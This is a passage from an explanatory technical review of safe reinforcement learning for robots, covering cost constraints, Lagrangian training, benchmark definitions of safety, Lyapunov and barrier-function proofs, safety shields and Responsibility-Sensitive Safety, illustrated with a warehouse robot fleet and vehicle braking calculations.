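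An almost-sure limit also requires the policy to take its remaining budget as an input. In the survey by Wachi and colleagues, the designer adds the remaining budget to the state, where it starts at $d$ and falls by $c_t$ at each step, and then requires that no step cost more than what is left. The York vehicle's policy did not have this input. The survey also presents the expected limit as a special case of a limit on the expected cost at each step, but the thresholds in its proof depend on the policy, so a designer couldn't write them down in advance.

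### The same guarantee in numbers

Suppose the supplier guarantees an average of one unsafe step per mission, where a step lasts a tenth of a second. One policy might have one unsafe step on every mission. Another might have none on 99 missions out of 100 and 100 unsafe steps, ten seconds in all, on the other. Both meet the guarantee. In the warehouse, there is a person in the robot's path on only 1 mission in 100, so if the cost counts closeness to such people, only the second pattern is possible. The guarantee therefore allows the robot to spend ten seconds too close to someone on every encounter.

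Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023) point out in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* that a policy can violate safety on every run and still satisfy a CMDP's constraint. Averaging only over missions with a person would help the assessor a good deal, but it would still mix brief breaches with long ones.

A supplier might instead quote a breach probability of 0.0001 per decision, and call the robot "99.99% safe". If the decisions are independent, the probability of at least one breach during an encounter mission is

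$$1 - (1-0.0001)^{1800} \approx 0.165$$

or about 16.5%. Over 40,000 encounters a year this comes to 6,600 breaches, where the fleet's target allows 0.2. The decisions probably aren't independent, since a robot that fails to notice someone now will often fail again a tenth of a second later. If the breaches cluster so strongly that a mission is either unsafe throughout or not at all, the fleet has only 4 bad missions a year. If no mission ever has more than one, it has 7,200. The figure per decision is compatible with anything in between.

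To secure the fleet's target of 0.000005 per encounter through an average-cost constraint, the designer can use the inequality above and require at most 0.000005 unsafe steps per encounter mission. As a fraction of all steps, this is

$$\frac{5\times10^{-6}}{1800} \approx 2.8\times10^{-9}$$

or about 3 in a billion. The constraint is stricter than the target. A robot that breached the distance on exactly 1 encounter in 200,000, for two seconds each time, would meet the target but exceed this average by a factor of 20.

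### How training adjusts the penalty

The usual way to train a policy under an expected-cost constraint is the Lagrangian method. It turns the constraint back into a penalty, but lets the algorithm find the weight. If $J_r$ is the policy's expected reward and $J_c$ its expected cost, the algorithm looks for

$$\max_\pi \ \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \ J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big)$$

where $\lambda$ is the penalty weight, or Lagrange multiplier. Training alternates between two updates. The algorithm runs a batch of missions with the current policy, measures the average cost $\hat J_c$, and sets

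$$\lambda \ \leftarrow\ \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\hat J_c - d)\big)$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. It then improves the policy as in ordinary reinforcement learning, with $r_t - \lambda c_t$ in place of the reward.

Suppose the designer allows an average of 1 unsafe step per encounter, the weight $\lambda$ starts at 2, and $\eta$ is 0.5. If the first batch averages 5 unsafe steps, the weight rises to $2 + 0.5\times 4 = 4$, and the policy loses 4 points for each unsafe step. If the next batch averages 0.2, the weight falls to 3.6, and the policy can take slightly more unsafe steps in exchange for deliveries. Ideally, the weight settles at a value that holds the average at the limit, or falls to zero if the limit doesn't restrict the policy.

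In practice the weight often overshoots. Because it adds up past excesses, it stays high after the policy has improved, which makes the policy too cautious. Once the weight falls, the policy exceeds the limit again. Engineers know this behaviour from thermostats and cruise control, and some researchers have borrowed their remedies. The PID Lagrangian variant also responds to the current excess and to how fast it is changing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that also estimates disturbances and compensates for them, and shows that the classic and PID updates are, in form, special cases of its own.

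The choice of optimiser also affects how the weight responds to a violation. *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) describes a version that updates the weight with Adam, an optimiser that rescales its steps, so the first step is the same size whether the policy exceeds its limit by 1 or by 1,000.

The final weight can be read as the reward that the policy would gain if the designer relaxed the limit by one unit. Chen and colleagues use this weight to bound the reward lost by replacing a whole-run limit with the stricter average-cost limit. The loss is at most about the weight times $\delta$, assuming a network flexible enough to represent any policy. When the constraint is easy to satisfy, the weight is small, so the replacement loses little reward.

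For a target as low as the fleet's, however, the measured cost provides almost no information. A policy exactly at the target has a breach in only about 5% of batches of 10,000 simulated encounters. In the other 95%, the average cost is zero, as it would be for a perfect policy. The supplier can train usefully only on a more frequent event, such as coming within a metre of a person.

### What the benchmarks count as safe

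Researchers mostly compare these methods on a family of simulated robots that began with OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019). A robot has to reach a place, press a button or push a box while avoiding hazards (circles on the floor that it can drive through), fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. By default the cost is 1 for an unsafe step and 0 otherwise. In their experiments, Ray and colleagues, who introduced Safety Gym, combined these dangers into a single constraint, so pressing the wrong button adds the same cost as hitting a gremlin. The easier version of the "reach a place" task also contains a vase that the robot can hit at a cost of 0.

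Safety Gym also changed the researchers' minds about constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Joshua Achiam and others had introduced in 2017. CPO calculates a suitable penalty from scratch at every update and changes the policy only slightly each time, with the aim of almost satisfying the constraint throughout training. Ray and colleagues compared it with Lagrangian methods on all 18 constrained tasks, scaling the results so that PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores costs, scored 1:

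| Method | Reward | Excess over the cost limit | Cost rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |

CPO removed less than half of the constraint violation. This surprised Ray and colleagues, one of whom, Achiam, had co-developed CPO. PPO-Lagrangian removed nearly all of the violation but lost three quarters of the reward.

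*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presented a successor, which has become the most widely used benchmark of its kind. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt some of its tasks to run much faster and added new ones. The study tested seven safe RL methods and plain PPO on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, with 500 million steps of training. It called a policy safe if its average cost over 128 test episodes was below 25, the usual limit in this family of benchmarks. A method won a task if it earned the most reward among those with safe policies.

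| Method | Tasks on which it was safe | Wins out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ignoring costs | 12% | 2 |
| PPO with a fixed penalty | 50% | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 96% | 2 |
| PID Lagrangian | 79% | 1 |
| FOCOPS, which bounds each policy update | 83% | 6 |
| P3O, which raises the penalty after violations | 71% | 8 |
| CRPO, which alternates between reward and cost | 58% | 3 |
| Sauté, which adds the remaining budget to the state | 25% | 1 |

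The pattern from Safety Gym has held up. PPO-Lagrangian is the most reliable method at staying within its limit, but it is rarely the best at the task. Results were worse when policies had to learn from camera images. On five of the eight tasks, no method learned anything meaningful from images, even when it ignored the safety constraint.

The word "safe" means very little in these tables. In one CRAX task, a spider-like robot incurs a cost whenever certain legs touch the floor, and each harder level adds another leg, although putting these legs down would not hurt anyone. Tomilin and colleagues also define the constraint as holding from every starting state, but they test an average over episodes.

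The limit of 25 would be useless for the fleet. Even if every robot stayed too close to the person for all 1,800 steps of every encounter mission, the average over all missions would be only 18 unsafe steps, and the fleet would count as safe. The benchmark's designers had a different purpose, which was to compare algorithms in arenas full of hazards. So a supplier who reports that its training method is "safe on Safety-Gymnasium" has not told the assessor whether people near its robots would be safe.

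### During training or only at the end

Some guarantees apply to every policy the robot tries while it learns, and others only to the policy that training eventually approaches. The survey by Wachi and colleagues records which of these guarantees, if any, each of about 40 algorithms has. It lists neither for CPO, PPO-Lagrangian, PID Lagrangian, FOCOPS or P3O, although most of them are available in popular software packages. Achiam and others did prove that CPO nearly satisfies the constraint at every update, but it still had large violations in Safety Gym.

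A guarantee that holds at convergence may not hold for the delivered policy, because real training stops after a finite number of steps. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a network to supply the penalty weights for limits that apply state by state, and proves that the process converges to an optimal policy. The assessor would still have to check how close the delivered policy came to that optimum. According to the survey, Sauté has an almost-sure guarantee after convergence, which is a stronger property than an average below 25, yet in the CRAX tests it kept the average below 25 on only a quarter of the tasks.

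A guarantee during training usually requires stronger assumptions. Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, developed an algorithm called MASE that limits the cost at every step. Before each action, it estimates the action's cost $\mu$ and an error margin $\Gamma$, and permits the action only if

$$\mu(s,a) + \Gamma(s,a) \ \le\ b_t$$

where $b_t$ is the limit at that step. If no action qualifies, the robot makes an emergency stop, and the algorithm subtracts a penalty from the reward for the action that led there. The penalty is larger when the error margins are small, since the stop is then more likely to have been necessary. In experiments in a grid world and Safety Gym, MASE committed no violations even during training.

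The proof assumes error margins that contain the true cost with high probability, and an emergency stop that returns the robot to its starting state from any situation. The second assumption is reasonable in a simulator, where the program can reset the episode. But a loaded robot moving at two metres per second can't return to its charger in a tenth of a second, and braking hard may throw a crate off.

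For the fleet, the importance of this difference depends on where the robots learn. If the supplier trains the policy in simulation and then freezes it, violations during training hurt nobody, and the assessor needs evidence about the final policy. If the robots keep learning on the warehouse floor, every intermediate policy controls robots working near pickers, so violations during training can injure people.

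The survey lists several methods that learn only from recorded data as safe during training, because the robot doesn't move while the algorithm learns. This label could mislead readers, since any motionless robot is safe in this sense and the label doesn't establish what the policy does once it runs.

### Whole-run limits on humanoids and drones

Mestres and colleagues tried to combine a guarantee during training with a limit on the whole run. At each update, their algorithm first calculates the change to the policy's weights that PPO would make, $\xi_{\text{PPO}}$. It then makes the closest change $\xi$ that satisfies

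$$\alpha V + \nabla V^{\top}\xi + \frac{\beta}{2}\|\xi\|^2 \ \le\ 0$$

Here $V$ is the amount by which the policy exceeds its limit, and is negative when the policy is below it. The middle term predicts how much the change will increase $V$, and the last term discourages large changes, for which the prediction is unreliable. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive. A policy well within its limit can usually make the PPO change without modification. A policy near the limit can move only slightly closer, and one beyond it has to move back.

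Mestres and colleagues proved that if the first policy is within the limit, all later ones stay within a small margin of it with high probability. If the first policy is outside, the excess shrinks to that margin. More trial runs reduce the margin because they reduce the errors in estimating $V$ and its gradient. The number of runs the theorem requires grows with the number of weights in the network. The walking policy has over 40,000 weights between its hidden layers alone, while the team simulated 2,048 robots at a time.

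When the team trained with the whole-run limit itself, learning tended to stall, possibly because a yes-or-no answer per episode gives the algorithm little to work with. They therefore trained with an average-cost constraint that implies the whole-run limit when there is no discounting. But they also used a discount factor of 0.99, which worked better in practice. By their own theorem, the bound on the probability of a violation then grows from $\delta$ to $\delta\kappa$, where

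$$\kappa = \frac{1-\gamma^{T+1}}{(T+1)(1-\gamma)\,\gamma^{T}}$$

The humanoid makes 500 decisions in a ten-second episode, which gives $\kappa \approx 30$. With $\delta = 0.1$, the theorem bounds the probability of a violation by 3. For the drone, with 1,000 decisions and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is about 115. Neither bound is informative, because a probability can't exceed 1. Mestres and colleagues explain that tightening the constraint by a factor of $\kappa$ restores the original bound, but they did not do this in their experiments, so the evidence of safety there comes from the trials.

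That evidence is fairly good. The team measured the fraction of episodes with at least one violation, which is much closer to what an assessor needs than an average cost. Besides walking, the humanoid learned to squat without its base dropping below 0.4 metres, and to crawl with its base and head no higher than 0.2 metres. In the squatting task, the new method was safer than PPO-Lagrangian for similar performance, and beat CPO on both safety and performance. PPO with a fixed penalty did about as well, but only with the right penalty weight, which varied a lot between tasks. With the new method, a simulated drone kept its violation rate low among moving obstacles, whereas increasing the penalties for ordinary PPO made training unstable. The real drone also avoided obstacles and stayed inside its arena, although the paper doesn't give the number of flights.

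The permitted probability is far too high where people could be harmed, and the team would presumably agree. If a robot is allowed to violate its limit in 10% of ten-second episodes, and the episodes are independent, it is allowed to violate the limit at least once in 85% of three-minute missions.

### Why cost is not harm

Ray and colleagues justify constraints by appealing to safety engineering. They argue that making a system safe means avoiding hazards, and that a constraint keeps the system away from the circumstances that lead to harm. This is a sensible reason to use constraints. But they also say that equal sums of costs typically correspond to equal amounts of safety risk, and whether that is true depends entirely on the cost function.

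Suppose the robot incurs a cost of 1 for every 0.1-second step it spends within half a metre of a person. If it passes a picker at a distance of 30 centimetres, 80 centimetres of its path lie within that zone. It needs about 27 steps to cover them at 0.3 metres per second, but only 4 at two metres per second. The faster pass is far more dangerous but has a much lower total cost, so a policy trained with this cost would learn to speed up near people.

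Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, object that an expected cost treats rare severe events like frequent mild ones. They propose measuring the longest series of consecutive unsafe steps. This would distinguish ten continuous seconds of danger from a hundred brief lapses. But it would also rate a slow pass through unsafe states as worse than a fast one, so it is a poor measure of severity when the main danger is the speed of impact.

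Some definitions in the field come close to the engineering sense. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) begins with several meanings of safety, including the control of recognised dangers to reach an acceptable level of risk. But its formal problem represents safety only through cost functions and bounds, and nothing requires the bounds to match what society accepts.

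Critics have argued that constrained learning only moves the problem of specifying good behaviour from the reward to the cost. Ray and colleagues reply that people can teach a cost function by example, just as they can a reward, and that a rule such as not striking a human applies whatever the robot's task. The rule does apply across tasks, but whether keeping the robot half a metre from people is enough to satisfy it depends on the robot's speed, its load and the floor, so someone has to check the distance again for each warehouse.

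For the fleet, a better event to count would be a breach of the separation distance at a speed that could injure someone. The supplier may still train the policy with any cost function that works, provided it reports the share of encounters in the final test in which such a breach occurs.

### "Risk" in risk-sensitive learning

Researchers also use "risk-sensitive" for methods that account for more than the average reward. Here "risk" means the spread of a policy's results, or how bad the worst of them are. One version limits the variance of the total reward, which Wachi and colleagues consider particularly useful in finance. Investors have good reason to prefer steady returns, but a steady reward doesn't protect a picker from a robot. If a robot delivered its load and hit someone on every mission, it would earn the same reward each time, so the variance, and therefore the risk by this measure,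 would be zero.

Ray and colleagues reject such measures for safety because they mix task performance with the danger it creates. The objection is weaker if the designer applies the measure to a separate cost. Conditional value at risk, for instance, is the average over the worst outcomes that make up a chosen fraction of the total. The two policies both average one unsafe step per mission, but over the worst 1% of missions, the policy with a brief lapse every time averages 1 unsafe step and the other averages 100.

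Even so, the result is still measured in unsafe steps. To turn it into risk in the engineering sense, the assessor would need to know how often those steps injure someone, and how badly. The chosen fraction also matters. In the warehouse, the worst 1% of missions could include every mission with a person in the path, so a breach on 1 encounter in 200,000 would again barely change the average.

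## Proving that a controller is stable or stays within limits

A limit on expected cost applies to the average over many missions. Control engineers have older methods for proving that a machine that starts in a certain set of states will stay within stated limits at every later moment. This is the strongest kind of behavioural guarantee, because it also covers starting states that nobody has tested. But the proof depends on a model of the machine and its surroundings. If the model is wrong, the machine can exceed its limits even though the proof contains no error.

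### Lyapunov functions and the region of attraction

Suppose a bump leaves a warehouse robot 40 centimetres to one side of its planned path. To prove that it will return, engineers look for a Lyapunov function, $V$, which assigns every state a number that is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else. If every step makes the number smaller, the robot has to approach its goal, much as a marble that only rolls downhill ends up at the bottom of a bowl.

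Let $f(x,u)$ be the state that follows when the controller takes action $u$ in state $x$. In the version that Berkenkamp and colleagues use, the condition is

$$V\big(f(x,\pi(x))\big) < V(x) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ with } 0 < V(x) \le c$$

The states with $V(x) \le c$ then form a region of attraction. A machine that starts there converges to the goal and can't leave the region, because leaving would require $V$ to rise above $c$. Engineers therefore only have to check one step from each state instead of an endless run.

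For the robot, let $V = e^2$, where $e$ is its distance from the path in metres. If the steering reduces $e$ by a tenth at each decision, $V$ shrinks by 19% each time, and after two seconds the distance has fallen from 40 centimetres to 5. If the robot can't detect its floor markings from more than a metre away, the condition fails beyond that distance, and the proof covers only $c = 1$.

Finding a suitable $V$ is usually the hard part. Energy is a good candidate for mechanical systems. Berkenkamp and colleagues used the estimated total cost of getting from each state to the goal, which is a by-product of training.

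### Learning to balance a pendulum without dropping it

Engineers can easily check the condition if they know $f$ exactly, but they rarely do. Berkenkamp and colleagues combined a rough model of the machine with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that learns the rough model's errors from measurements and gives an error bar with each prediction. Their proof assumes that neither the dynamics nor the policy has sudden jumps, that the first policy works close to the goal, and that a Lyapunov function is known. It also assumes that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true next state lies within the error bars for every state and action throughout learning.

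Nobody can check infinitely many states, so the algorithm uses a grid in which every state lies within a distance $\tau$ of some grid point. At each grid point it calculates $U(x)$, the highest value that $V$ could have after the next step given the error bars, and requires

$$U(x) < V(x) - L\tau$$

The constant $L$ limits how much the decrease in $V$ can differ between neighbouring states, so the margin $L\tau$ covers the states between grid points. If every grid point with $V(x) \le c$ passes the check, the whole set $\{x : V(x) \le c\}$ is a region of attraction with probability at least $1-\delta$.

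In each round of learning, the algorithm adjusts the policy and finds the largest $c$ that passes the check. It then picks the state and action with the widest error bar among those that provably lead back into the region, drives the machine to that state, takes the action and measures what happens. The new measurement narrows the error bars, which often allows a larger region in the next round.

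The test used a simulated pendulum that a motor had to balance upright. Beyond a certain angle, the motor was too weak to bring it back. The rough model underestimated the pendulum's mass and ignored friction, so the first policy pushed too gently and worked only near the top. After 50 measurements, a small neural network could recover from a much larger range of states. The estimated region lay inside the true one, and the pendulum never fell.

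The theorem's error bars were so wide that learning would have been slow, so Berkenkamp and colleagues fixed them at two standard deviations in the experiment. They explain that this makes a decrease in $V$ highly probable at each state separately, but not at every state simultaneously. At two standard deviations, roughly 1 prediction in 20 falls outside its error bars, so with 1,000 independent grid points about 50 would. Errors at neighbouring points are far from independent, which makes it more likely that all the error bars hold at once, but the theorem's probability of $1-\delta$ still doesn't apply to this run.

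The grid also limits the method to simple machines. A pendulum has two state variables, angle and speed, so 100 values of each make 10,000 grid points, while 100 values of each of six variables would make a trillion.

Later researchers mostly stopped using the model and the grid. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) reports a decisive shift since 2017 towards methods that learn without a model of the machine. It also lists the need for a known, working first policy as a drawback of the 2017 approach. By 2019 one group had used Lyapunov functions to enforce limits on expected cost and tested this on tasks that included real indoor navigation. In 2021 another group trained a neural network to serve as the Lyapunov function, penalising it at sampled states where its value was negative or rising. Work from 2025 covers four-rotor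 drones and small power grids.

These methods can handle more complicated machines, but their guarantees are often weaker. A learned function that decreases at every sampled state may still increase between samples, a possibility that the margin $L\tau$ ruled out. Kushwaha and Biron list the validity of such approximate functions as an open problem, especially when conditions change after training. An assessor who receives a "learned Lyapunov certificate" should ask whether anyone has checked it between the samples, which requires a proof about the network itself.

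### Why a stable robot can still hit someone

A robot can be stable and still hit a picker standing on its path, because the Lyapunov function $V$ measures only the robot's distance from the path. $V$ is therefore close to zero when they collide. A larger region of attraction would only let the robot return to the same path from further away.

Suppose the robot instead stops a metre short of the picker, still slightly off the path, and never moves again. It doesn't hit the picker, but it never delivers its load, and it fails the stability condition because $V$ stays constant above zero.

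Stability can still matter for safety. A forklift that sways more after each correction may tip over, and a proof that the swaying dies out addresses that hazard. But for collisions, the assessor needs a different proof, that the forklift stays out of certain states whether or not it reaches its destination.

### Barrier functions and stopping distance

A barrier function $h$ marks the edge of a permitted set. It is positive inside the set, zero on the edge and negative outside. The version for a controller that acts in steps is

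$$h(x_{k+1}) \ \ge\ (1-\eta)\,h(x_k), \qquad 0 \le \eta \le 1$$

With $\eta = 0.1$, the machine may use at most a tenth of its remaining margin at each step, so the margin can shrink but never becomes negative. The condition does not otherwise restrict the machine's movement. Kushwaha and Biron use the opposite sign convention, with $h$ negative inside the set, so an assessor should check which convention applies before interpreting an inequality.

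A control barrier function must leave the controller, in every permitted state, at least one available action that satisfies the inequality. The controller can then keep the machine within the permitted set indefinitely, which makes the set invariant. This rules out some obvious candidates. In Kushwaha and Biron's running example, a cart on a track balances a pole, and the function for the track's limits depends only on the cart's position. But a cart moving fast near the end of the track will leave it whatever the controller does, because the motor can change the cart's speed only gradually. A function that measures only the distance between a robot and a person has the same fault.

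The function for the robot therefore has to include its speed. Let $d$ be the distance to a person standing still, $v$ the robot's speed, $\rho$ its reaction time and $b$ its braking deceleration. During the reaction time the robot covers $\rho v$. It then brakes for $v/b$ seconds at an average speed of $v/2$, which adds $v^2/2b$. A suitable function is

$$h(d,v) = d - \Big(\rho v + \frac{v^2}{2b}\Big)$$

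If the robot starts to respond while $h$ is still at least zero, it stops before it hits the person. At 1.5 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking at 2 metres per second squared, it needs

$$0.2\times1.5 + \frac{1.5^2}{2\times2} = 0.30 + 0.5625 \approx 0.86 \text{ metres}$$

The 0.2 seconds have to cover the scanner's delay, the wait of up to 0.1 seconds for the next decision, and the brakes' delay.

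This proof holds whatever policy the robot's network has learned, however badly it was trained, as long as something else starts the brakes in time.

### Shields and three ways to change an action

A safety filter, which many researchers call a shield, tests each action before the robot carries it out. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 47 studies that use such tests. An action passes only if every state it could lead to is permitted and offers a further action that would also pass. By induction, a robot that starts in a state where some action passes will always have another that passes. The test may reject harmless actions, but it must never pass one that could lead to a state that isn't permitted.

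Suppose a robot is approaching a picker, the policy commands 1.5 metres per second, and only speeds up to 1.1 would pass:

| Method | What happens to the command | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | The shield substitutes a random action that passes, or a fixed fallback | A random speed up to 1.1, or a full stop |
| Projection | The shield substitutes the closest action that passes | 1.1 metres per second |
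| Masking | The policy can choose only from actions that pass | The policy's preferred speed up to 1.1 |

Krasowski and colleagues compared these methods on a simulated pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, with five learning algorithms and ten training runs for each. No shielded policy left the permitted set, while the unshielded ones sometimes did, even after their training had converged. Replacement earned the most reward on average and intervened least. With projection, small numerical errors could leave the calculation without a solution. Projection also tended to put the machine at the edge of the permitted set, where few actions would be allowed at the next step.

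The perfect record is weak evidence of how the shield would perform on a real quadrotor, because the disturbances in the simulation came from the same limited range that the shield assumed. The experiment tested the software and the proof, but not that assumption. Krasowski and colleagues state that the guarantee holds only if the model covers the real machine's behaviour and perception is correct within known error limits.

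A shield also needs a state it can always fall back on, usually a full stop. In *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thumm, Pelat and Althoff, 2023), a robot arm works near a person and keeps moving only if it could still brake to a stop without entering any space the person could reach by then. In simulation, the shield intervened on 2.5% of steps. Checking each whole action in advance, and changing it if it would trigger the shield, reduced this to about 0.25%, or from ten interventions to one in a full episode of 400 steps. In the warehouse, fewer interventions would be safer as well as more convenient, since a hard stop can throw a crate off the robot.

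The two studies report different results for a simpler remedy, which is to subtract some reward whenever the shield intervenes. Krasowski and colleagues found that this penalty improved performance. In one of the tasks that Thumm and colleagues took from Safety Gym, a penalty of 0.01 had no effect, while with 0.1 the policy avoided triggering the shield so strictly that it neglected its task. The right penalty probably depends on the task, so developers would have to tune it for each one.

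A shield may also depend on knowing where every obstacle is. In the same tests, Thumm and colleagues gave it the exact position of each one, because a laser scanner can miss an obstacle behind another. They also left the wrong buttons out of its guarantee, because a correct button can become a wrong one at the moment the robot touches it, when stopping doesn't help. For the fleet, the assessor should ask how the shield detects people. If it uses the same scanner as the policy, both may miss the picker in black trousers.

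Stopping can also leave the robot stuck. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) describes a test in which a policy was trained in a small grid and new obstacles then blocked its usual route. Without a shield, the robot ran into an obstacle. A basic shield that replaced every rejected action with "stop" prevented the collision, but the robot then stayed in front of the obstacle forever. The paper's shield simulates the possible next moves, including its own corrections, and with a horizon of one step it found a way round.

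Looking ahead this way took 1.15 seconds of computing per step in a grid of at most 49 cells, and 1.76 seconds with a horizon of two, but the warehouse robot has to decide every tenth of a second. People walking around would make the problem harder, because an obstacle that can move one cell per step could be in any of 25 cells by the third step, and a shield with a hard guarantee has to avoid all of them.

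Many researchers now try to prove both properties together. At each step, the controller looks for the action that satisfies the barrier condition and is closest to the policy's choice. If satisfying that condition conflicts with decreasing the Lyapunov function, the controller lets the function rise, with a penalty. According to Kushwaha and Biron, such combinations have been the most active part of the field since 2022. Deadlock remains an open problem for shields based on barrier functions. If a picker is in a robot's path, the robot will wait, and it may wait indefinitely if the picker doesn't move.

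### The same proof on a wet floor

Suppose someone has just mopped the aisle, and the robot can brake at only 1 metre per second squared. The shield still uses 2. It waits until the picker is 0.86 metres away, as the proof allows, and the robot covers 0.30 metres before the brakes act. Over the remaining 0.5625 metres its speed falls to

$$\sqrt{1.5^2 - 2\times1\times0.5625} = \sqrt{1.125} \approx 1.06 \text{ metres per second}$$

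and it hits the picker at that speed, with half of its original kinetic energy. The theorem is still true, because it states what happens if the robot brakes at 2 metres per second squared. On this floor the robot doesn't, so the theorem has nothing to say about this collision.

Suppose the floor is wet in 1 encounter out of 1,000, and in 1 of every 20 wet encounters the robot brakes at the last permitted moment. The fleet would have 40 wet encounters a year and hit someone in 2 of them, while its target allows only 0.2 breaches of the separation distance a year. The rate of late braking may also be higher than 1 in 20, because slowing down early reduces reward, and a policy that trains with a shield can learn to drive at full speed until the shield intervenes. In that case the robots would hit up to 40 people a year, even though the proof is correct.

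The designer could assume the lower braking rate everywhere. The robot would then need 1.43 metres at the same speed, or it could keep the 0.86 metres and drive at no more than about 1.1 metres per second. Either change would make every delivery on a dry floor a little slower.

The proof also relies on an assumption about how the picker behaves. The robot takes 0.95 seconds to stop on a dry floor, and a picker walking towards it at 1.2 metres per second covers 1.14 metres in that time. This raises the distance needed to 2 metres, even if the brakes work perfectly.

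### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

There is a well-known proof of the same kind for road vehicles. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which the three researchers developed at Mobileye, a maker of automated driving systems. They intended it as an alternative to proving safety by mileage, which they considered infeasible for very low accident rates.

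"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" aims to prove that a self-driving car will never cause an accident. A proof that it will never be in one is impossible, because a car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot ensure that none of them will hit it. The paper bases its rules on the legal duty to take reasonable care. They include not hitting anyone from behind, not cutting in recklessly, and being careful where visibility is limited.

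This guarantee covers only collisions that are the controller's fault, so people can still be harmed in others. Krasowski and colleagues note that researchers often weaken their specifications so that unavoidable collisions caused by others don't count as violations. An assessor following Guide 51 has to count these collisions, even when a picker caused one by stepping out from behind a rack.

The best-known RSS rule gives the minimum distance to a car in front:

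$$d_{\min} = \max\Big\{0,\ v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\Big\}$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the rear car's reaction time. The rear car may accelerate at up to $a$ during that time, then brakes at $b_{\min}$ or harder. The front car brakes at no more than $b_{\max}$. The formula is the robot's stopping distance, adjusted because the rear car may still be speeding up when the front car brakes and because the front car also needs some distance to stop.

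Whenever the gap becomes too small, the rear car has to stay within the acceleration limit for the reaction time, then brake at $b_{\min}$ or harder until the gap is large enough again or the car has stopped. The proof is by induction over time. The car starts with a large enough gap, and each time the gap becomes too small, this response prevents a collision until the danger has passed.

Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes the approach more as a way to break safety down into concrete, checkable conditions than as a way to drive. The rule can also work as a shield. In *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023), an ordinary controller drives the car, and a simpler one takes over to carry out the proper response whenever the gap is too small. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study in the formal verification of RSS, also covers cars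 driving towards each other, which share the responsibility because both have to brake. A warehouse can't rely on such a rule, because a picker who is looking at a list may not stop for a robot.

### The dispute over the parameters

The guarantee depends on the values assumed in the formula. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that if the front car brakes harder than $b_{\max}$, "the inductive proof breaks and there might be an accident". A higher $b_{\max}$ would make this rarer but would increase the required distance. At the extreme, the car would have to treat every car in front as stationary, and traffic could not flow normally. They therefore want regulators to set reasonable values, which could differ between human and automated drivers and between dry, wet and icy roads.

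In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) examined how well such values could hold in practice. Intel, which was using RSS in a test fleet with Mobileye, funded the work and employed Weast, so the criticism came from people who wanted the method to succeed. The three researchers confirmed the formula for common situations but pointed out that braking also depends on slope, bends, tyres, hot or wet brakes, and the exact strip of road under each wheel. A front car might brake on a cleared strip of road while the car behind it, slightly to one side, slides on ice.

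Their calculations show how much this matters. Both cars travel at 25 metres per second, or 90 kilometres per hour, and the front car brakes at up to 1 g, the acceleration due to gravity. The rear car reacts in half a second, during which it may accelerate at 0.3 g:

| Rear car brakes at no less than | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| 1 g | 16.7 m |
| 0.6 g | 40.5 m |
| 0.4 g | 70.3 m |
| 0.3 g | 100.1 m |
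| 0.1 g | 338.2 m |
| 0.05 g | 695.3 m |

Suppose the rear car keeps the 40.5 metres that the formula requires for braking at 0.6 g, but can brake at only 0.4 g because the road is wet. If the front car brakes at 1 g, the rear car hits it at about 15 metres per second, or 55 kilometres per hour. Planning for ice would prevent this, but the car would then leave a gap of 700 metres even on dry roads, which few drivers would accept.

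Koopman and colleagues also found situations that the original formula doesn't handle. It compares only where the two cars come to rest, which is enough if the front car can brake harder than the rear car must, as the original proof assumes. If the front car can brake at only 0.3 g and the rear car at 1 g, the formula gives a minimum distance of zero, because the rear car needs much less room to stop. But the rear car would hit the front car during its half-second reaction time, before it started braking. The corrected formula requires 1.4 metres. Unlike the wet-road problem, this error could not be found by measuring the brakes, only by checking whether the formula covered every moment of the manoeuvre.

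They handle changing conditions by dividing the operational design domain (the conditions under which a system is designed to work) into many small parts. Each part has its own braking limits and its own proven distance, and the car switches between them as conditions change. The proofs remain exact, and the uncertainty is now about whether the car has correctly recognised the conditions it is in.

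Both sides expect different values on wet roads and ice, so they agree on more than the criticism suggests. Regulation could settle who is to blame when a front car brakes unusually hard, but it can't change how slippery a road is. Because an assessor has to estimate how often people get hurt, the approach of Koopman and colleagues is more useful for assessing the car's own braking.

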